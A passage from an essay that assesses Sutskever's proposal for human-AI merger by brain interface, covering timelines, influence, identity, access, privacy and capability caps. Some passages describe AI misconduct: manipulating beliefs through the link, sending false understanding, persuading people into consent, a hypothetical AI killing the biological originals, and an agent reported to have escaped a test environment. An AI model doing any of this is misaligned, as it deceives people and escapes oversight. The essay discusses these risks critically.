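Brains adapt to new inputs, which is the best reason for optimism. In the 2025 interview, Patel mentioned that in people born blind, other senses take over the area that normally handles vision. Sutskever added that some people lose half of their brain in childhood and still have all the usual regions in the remaining half. They weren't discussing merger (the topic was how evolution builds in desires), but the examples suggest that a brain could learn to use signals from an AI without anyone first working out its code. However, brains are most adaptable in childhood, and Sutskever's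 proposal is for adults too.

Bostrom anticipated this hope and had a good reply. If the brain can learn to interpret any new stream of signals, we could show it the same information on a screen. A screen needs no surgery, and the visual system is already very good at finding patterns, so an optimist has to explain what an implant would add.

AI might be able to learn the translation for each person. Researchers have used AI to reconstruct, from brain scans, the pictures people were looking at. In 2024 Paul Scotti and colleagues trained such a system on several people and adapted it to a new person with only one hour of scans. An hour would hardly have been enough if every brain's format were wholly private, so Bostrom's claim may be too strong, at least for vision. A future interface might find the patterns that stand for "tariff" and "retaliation" in a particular brain and activate them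 in the right combination.

This would work best for ideas the person already has. A superintelligence would presumably also have ideas that no human has ever had, and the person's brain would have no existing pattern to activate for those. The person would have to learn them by forming new connections in the brain. An interface might make that much quicker, like a tutor who can see exactly what a pupil has misunderstood, and it might keep people better informed than any report could. But learning would still take time, and the AI would move on to other ideas in the meantime.

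### Which would come first?

Sutskever told Patel that AI able to learn as well as a person, and then become superhuman, was "like 5 to 20" years away, or between 2030 and 2045. Others in the field expect it sooner. Blania helped start Merge partly because he had come to think AGI might arrive very soon. The past year's progress makes the early end of Sutskever's range look more plausible than the late end.

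The interface is further off. Chowdhry (2026), in *Merge Labs*, describes the company's mission as long-term, and Blania told Core Memory that the work would "probably take many years". Implants that restore speech or computer use to paralysed people could plausibly be on sale by the early 2030s. A device that reads from and writes to much of a healthy brain seems unlikely before the 2040s, even if the research goes well. Nobody knows how a device that transmits understanding would work, so there is no sensible way to estimate when one might arrive.

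Producing the implants would add more years. Carolina Aguilar, who runs the interface company INBRAIN, said in The Debrief's *Neuralink reaches 21 patients as Elon Musk continues push* that "high-volume" production realistically means hundreds of implants a year, moving toward the low thousands and perhaps eventually tens of thousands. At 10,000 a year, reaching a million people would take a century. A device worn outside the head could spread much faster, which is one reason Merge's approach is worth trying.

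This order of events is a serious problem for Musk, who wanted the interface before superintelligence. It matters less to Sutskever's proposal, which was for merger in the long run, after a safe first period. The AIs of that period could do much of the research, and might finish in a few years what would take human scientists a century. Trials would still take time, since learning what an implant does to a brain over ten years means either waiting ten years or trusting a simulation. Until the device was ready, people would have to rely on the universal income and AI delegates that Sutskever did not expect to last.

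## Would merger keep people safe and in charge?

Even if aligned AIs designed the interface, trials found no medical harm, and it passed on an AI's understanding as Sutskever imagined, his conclusion would still depend on other premises he left unstated, about influence, competition, identity and access. Few people seem to have responded directly to his remarks on merger. Most of the critics below were writing about other merger proposals or about superintelligence in general.

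### What the link would let in

An AI that can only talk to a person has to persuade them, but one with a link that writes to much of their brain might not need to. It could alter what they believe or want, and to them this would feel like an ordinary change of mind. Merging with a misaligned AI would therefore be worse than delegating to one, since a person who delegates can at least become suspicious of the AI's reports.

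Sutskever has a good answer to this, since he proposed merger only for the period after the first powerful systems have turned out to care for people. Those systems could even help guard the link.

But he assumed this only of the first systems, and Patel had asked about a world with bad actors and many AIs, some of them misaligned. A hostile AI that arrived later could break into people's brains as well as their computers. The AI half of each pair would presumably also need updates, and a bad update could do as much damage as a break-in.

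Another question is whose values the AI has. Fortune quotes Altman as saying that rumours of people thinking they have "sufficiently solved alignment" make him nervous, and that the question always comes back to "aligned to whose values?" An AI that cares about all sentient life and a parent who cares mostly about her own children have somewhat different goals. If the AI were her delegate, it could refuse an instruction, and she would know that they disagreed. It is unclear whether she would notice a disagreement inside one merged mind, or which side would win. Sutskever told Patel that people might not like the results if a sufficiently powerful system cared for sentient life too single-mindedly.

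If the link passed on everything the AI understood, the AI would struggle to hide a plan from the person it was joined to. This is probably the best safety argument for merger, though Sutskever did not make it. It works only if the AI cannot choose what to send, because a dishonest AI could send a false understanding, which the person would experience as insight. To rule that out, engineers would need an independent way to check what the AI was thinking. If they had one, they could use it on AI delegates without operating on anyone.

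### Who would be doing the deciding?

Mitchell_Porter, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, raised the objection about influence before Sutskever's interview, while discussing small groups that might use AI to seize power. Porter thinks superintelligence will almost certainly end human rule, though not necessarily human life. AIs and people might rule together, but the AI part would do most of the ruling because it would do most of the thinking behind each decision. Porter expects even the owners of obedient AIs to end up dominated by their own tools, through "the submergence of the human component in the tide of AI cognition".

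The obvious reply is that whoever does the most thinking does not always decide. Patel's example of the brainstem and the cortex illustrates this. Hunger involves very little thought but still gets people to eat, and the cortex works out where to find food. Perhaps the human half of a merged pair could likewise supply the desires, and the AI half could work out how to satisfy them.

This shows that such an arrangement is possible, but it is not very reassuring, because the cortex does not always comply. People diet and take vows of celibacy. They also use contraception, which satisfies an urge while preventing the births it evolved to produce. A far cleverer AI half could presumably find many more ways to satisfy a human wish while defeating its purpose.

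Nobody knows how to copy the arrangement, either. Sutskever told Patel that it was "really mysterious" how evolution gave people their social desires. He could see how genes might make people want food that smells good, because smell is a chemical signal. But no sensor detects social standing. The brain has to work it out from many clues, and he knew of no good hypothesis about how genes make people care about it. Engineers would face a similar problem in making the AI part of a merged person care about what the human part wants.

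One could test whether the person in a merged pair has influence by asking whether the pair would have made other decisions if the person had wanted something quite different. If the decisions would have been the same, the person has no influence over them, however well they understand what is going on.

### The cost of a slow half

Even if the human half had real influence, it might make the pair too slow to compete. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job has limited benefits, because the rest takes as long as before. If a share *h* of the job has to run at human speed and everything else runs *s* times faster, the whole job runs 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*) times faster. The table applies this rule, known as Amdahl's law, to a job that would take a person 100 hours, with an AI that works 1,000 times faster. The numbers are illustrative, since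 nobody knows what they would be for a merged pair.

| Share of the job at human speed | Time for the whole job | Times faster than a person |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 hours 6 minutes | 20 |
| 1% | 1 hour 6 minutes | 91 |
| 0.1% | 12 minutes | 500 |
| None (AI alone) | 6 minutes | 1,000 |

If a person still did 5 per cent of the work at human speed, a better AI would hardly help, because even an infinitely fast one would make the pair only 20 times faster than a person working alone.

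Designers could avoid the delay by letting the AI act immediately and having the person understand a moment later. The pair would then be as fast as the AI alone, but the person would have no say in what the AI did.

A compromise would be to consult the person only before the steps that matter most, such as signing a treaty. If that took 0.1 per cent of the job, the person would have six minutes to judge what would have been nearly 100 hours of human work. At the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimated, they could take in about 720 words in that time. Sutskever's interface may help most here, because if it could get around that limit, the person could understand enough in six minutes to use a veto sensibly.

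People might also keep a role in decisions by improving them. The usual example comes from chess. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and computers, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, concluded that weak players with a good method for working with their computers could beat both a strong computer alone and strong players who used their computers badly.

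The advantage did not last, because chess programs have improved so much that a grandmaster who overrules one today is usually making a mistake. Correspondence chess, whose players have days to choose a move and may consult programs, still has human champions, but nearly all top-level games end in draws. People do little harm there, partly because there is time to wait for them. In a game with three minutes on the clock, a computer that had to explain each move to its human partner would be at a serious disadvantage.

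But a trade negotiation, unlike chess, has no fixed aim, so somebody has to decide what to want. People may remain useful much longer for making that decision, although an AI could also learn what they want by asking.

Sutskever expected competition to produce specialized AIs, with one company's better at litigation, for example, and another's better at some other complicated business. He also thought that superintelligence could be narrow and still useful. A person linked to several narrow AIs might have a role coordinating their work. Patel objected that an AI able to learn as people do could learn every job in the economy. Sutskever called this a valid argument, but his intuition was that this would not happen.

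The best reply to the competition objection is that societies already protect slow procedures they value. A jury trial takes longer than a judge's ruling, and an election takes longer than an appointment. A law could likewise require a merged person to approve large payments or the use of weapons. But a country with such a law might lose business, or a war, to a country without one.

Capping AI would help more. If AI could work only 20 times faster than people instead of 1,000, the merged pair that does 5 per cent of its work at human speed would still be about 10 times faster than a person. AI alone would be about twice as fast as the pair, instead of about fifty times as fast. A real cap would probably limit intelligence more than speed, but the gap might shrink similarly.

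### Would the same person come out?

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks people who merge with AI could die without knowing it. In a passage that Fortune quotes, she warns that chips could replace the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness and leave a "zombie", which behaves like a person but feels nothing. Even if that did not happen, she writes, after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you".

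Many enthusiasts for merger think of a person as a pattern of information, like a program that could run on different machines. In *Artificial You* (2019), Schneider objects that, on this view, drastically changing the pattern is the sort of thing that would end the person.

One answer is that people survive great changes all the time, as long as the changes are gradual. A woman of sixty may remember almost nothing of being six, but each day of her life she kept most of the memories, intentions and character she had the day before. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit called this overlapping chain psychological continuity. He suggested that the links from one day to the next are strong enough if there are at least half as many as nearly every actual person has. He also argued that this continuity matters more than strict identity, and that the question "is it still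 me?" may sometimes have no definite answer.

A slow merger could easily pass Parfit's test, which depends only on how many links survive. A person who kept all her memories and gained a million times as many would still pass. Sutskever's interface would also add understanding without necessarily replacing any of the brain, which makes Schneider's zombies less of a worry.

This is a fairly good answer to the charge that merger is suicide, but Sutskever needs the person to keep influencing decisions as well as survive. The person's old memories and wishes could all survive and still have almost no effect on what the pair decides.

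Torres has a different worry about identity. Altman has said he would love to have his brain uploaded to the cloud, but Torres expects uploaded minds to share memories and personality traits so easily that they would merge into one "hive mind". Implants could make people's thinking less independent without going nearly that far. If millions of people took their understanding of a new tax from copies of the same AI, a vote on it would reflect far fewer independent opinions than it appeared to.

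People also couldn't simply ask an aligned AI whether merger was safe. Mitchell_Porter discusses a story in which a well-meaning AI copies everyone's brain and then kills the biological originals. Porter suggests that such an AI might be wrong about what a person is, even if it was right about what is good for people. Asking for consent might not prevent the mistake, because a superhumanly persuasive AI could get everyone to agree.

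### Who gets in, and who can stay out

Torres doubts that most people would be offered the chance to merge. In an essay about Altman's ambitions, Torres asks who would own the computers that digital minds run on and who would be allowed to merge. Torres argues that the technology billionaires would never let the masses join them, citing as evidence that the billionaires live in gated communities, have bunkers and want to flee to Mars.

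This shows that some rich people want to be safe, but not that they would refuse to sell a product. Companies usually make more money from a billion customers than from a thousand, which is how mobile phones reached most of the world. OpenAI says it wants to distribute the benefits of AI "as widely as possible" and does not want power concentrated among a few companies, governments or individuals. A company's account of its own aims is weak evidence, but companies do have a commercial motive to sell widely. Even so, the first people to merge could have years to set the rules for everyone else.

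Torres's question about ownership is harder to answer. The AI half of a merged person would presumably run in a data centre owned by somebody else, and some people with implants have already been harmed by depending on a company. Around 2020 Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants, leaving more than 350 people with devices in their eyes that might be impossible to repair. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, had an experimental implant that warned her of seizures. She felt that it had become part of her, but she had to have it removed when its maker ran out of money. Someone who did most of their thinking with an AI would lose far more if the provider failed or raised its prices.

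Governments would not need to force people to merge, because employers could prefer applicants who had, much as many now expect everyone to have a phone. People might refuse for religious or medical reasons, or because they dislike the idea, as Sutskever does. A society could guarantee those who refused an income, a vote and a delegate, but Sutskever proposed merger because he did not trust such arrangements to last.

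They would also give up a great deal of privacy. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, and in 2023 its supreme court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's data. Colorado extended its privacy law to neural data in 2024. These rules suit devices that collect a limited amount of data for a particular purpose. A merged AI would need access to nearly everything the person was thinking, including things they would never say aloud, and anyone who could inspect the AI might be able to read those thoughts.

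### Limiting AI instead

Many of these problems arise because merger tries to bring people up to AI's level. The main alternative is to stop AI from getting too far ahead of them. In the interview, Sutskever predicted that AI companies would become "much more paranoid" about safety once AI began to feel powerful, and that governments and the public would want to act.

A year later, on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". It also says that competition drives progress and that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. Any limit would have to hold up under both pressures.

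Altman and Brockman want AI labs to agree on a series of thresholds and to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each one. According to Constantin, the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Shared rules are meant to keep cautious labs from falling behind. OpenAI says it paused work on its strongest models in September because an agent had escaped from a closed test environment, and that the pause set it back against its competitors. But the proposal does not specify where the first threshold should be, who would check that labs comply, or what would happen if one did not.

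The education writer Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, because a limit that rises later can still stop a lab today. But Downes is right about the proposal as it stands, because it sets no figure and names no inspector, so each lab could decide for itself that it had complied.

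The choice of measure is also a problem. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options, so lower scores are better. Perplexity may be a good way to compare models, but in 2022 researchers at Redwood Research found that people are worse at predicting text than even small language models. AI therefore overtook people on this measure years ago, and the score is a poor guide to how far ahead it is in law, politics or anything else people need to follow.

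Altman added on X that the limits could rise as safety measures improve and "as human capabilities grow" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The two approaches could then work together, with labs holding AI to a level that people can follow and raising the limit as better interfaces let people follow more. But if merged people counted as "people", any improvement in the AI inside them would increase their abilities and so raise the limit. Someone would also have to decide whether to measure AI against an ordinary person or the most enhanced one.

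A limit on AI capability has large advantages over merger. Nobody needs surgery or has to wonder whether they will survive it, and people who dislike the idea of an implant lose nothing. If AI delegates were only somewhat more capable than their owners, the owners could check their work. But a limit would also delay some of the medical and scientific progress that OpenAI gives as a reason to continue developing AI.

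Enforcing limits is harder. In Hyperdimensional, Ball preferred merger partly because he thought limits would require too much surveillance and coercion. That may be too pessimistic for now, because the largest training runs need huge data centres, which governments can find and inspect without monitoring personal computers. Enforcement will become more difficult if smaller computers can do the same work. Labs can also hold back on their own, as Anthropic did when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but such a short delay does little to keep AI from getting too far ahead of people.

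Sutskever's point about shelf life applies to a cap as much as to a universal income, because both are political arrangements. Governments and companies would have to maintain the cap for as long as anyone could build something stronger. Merged people would probably also need a cap, or laws protecting slower minds, to stop AIs working alone from leaving them behind, even though merger changes people instead of rules.
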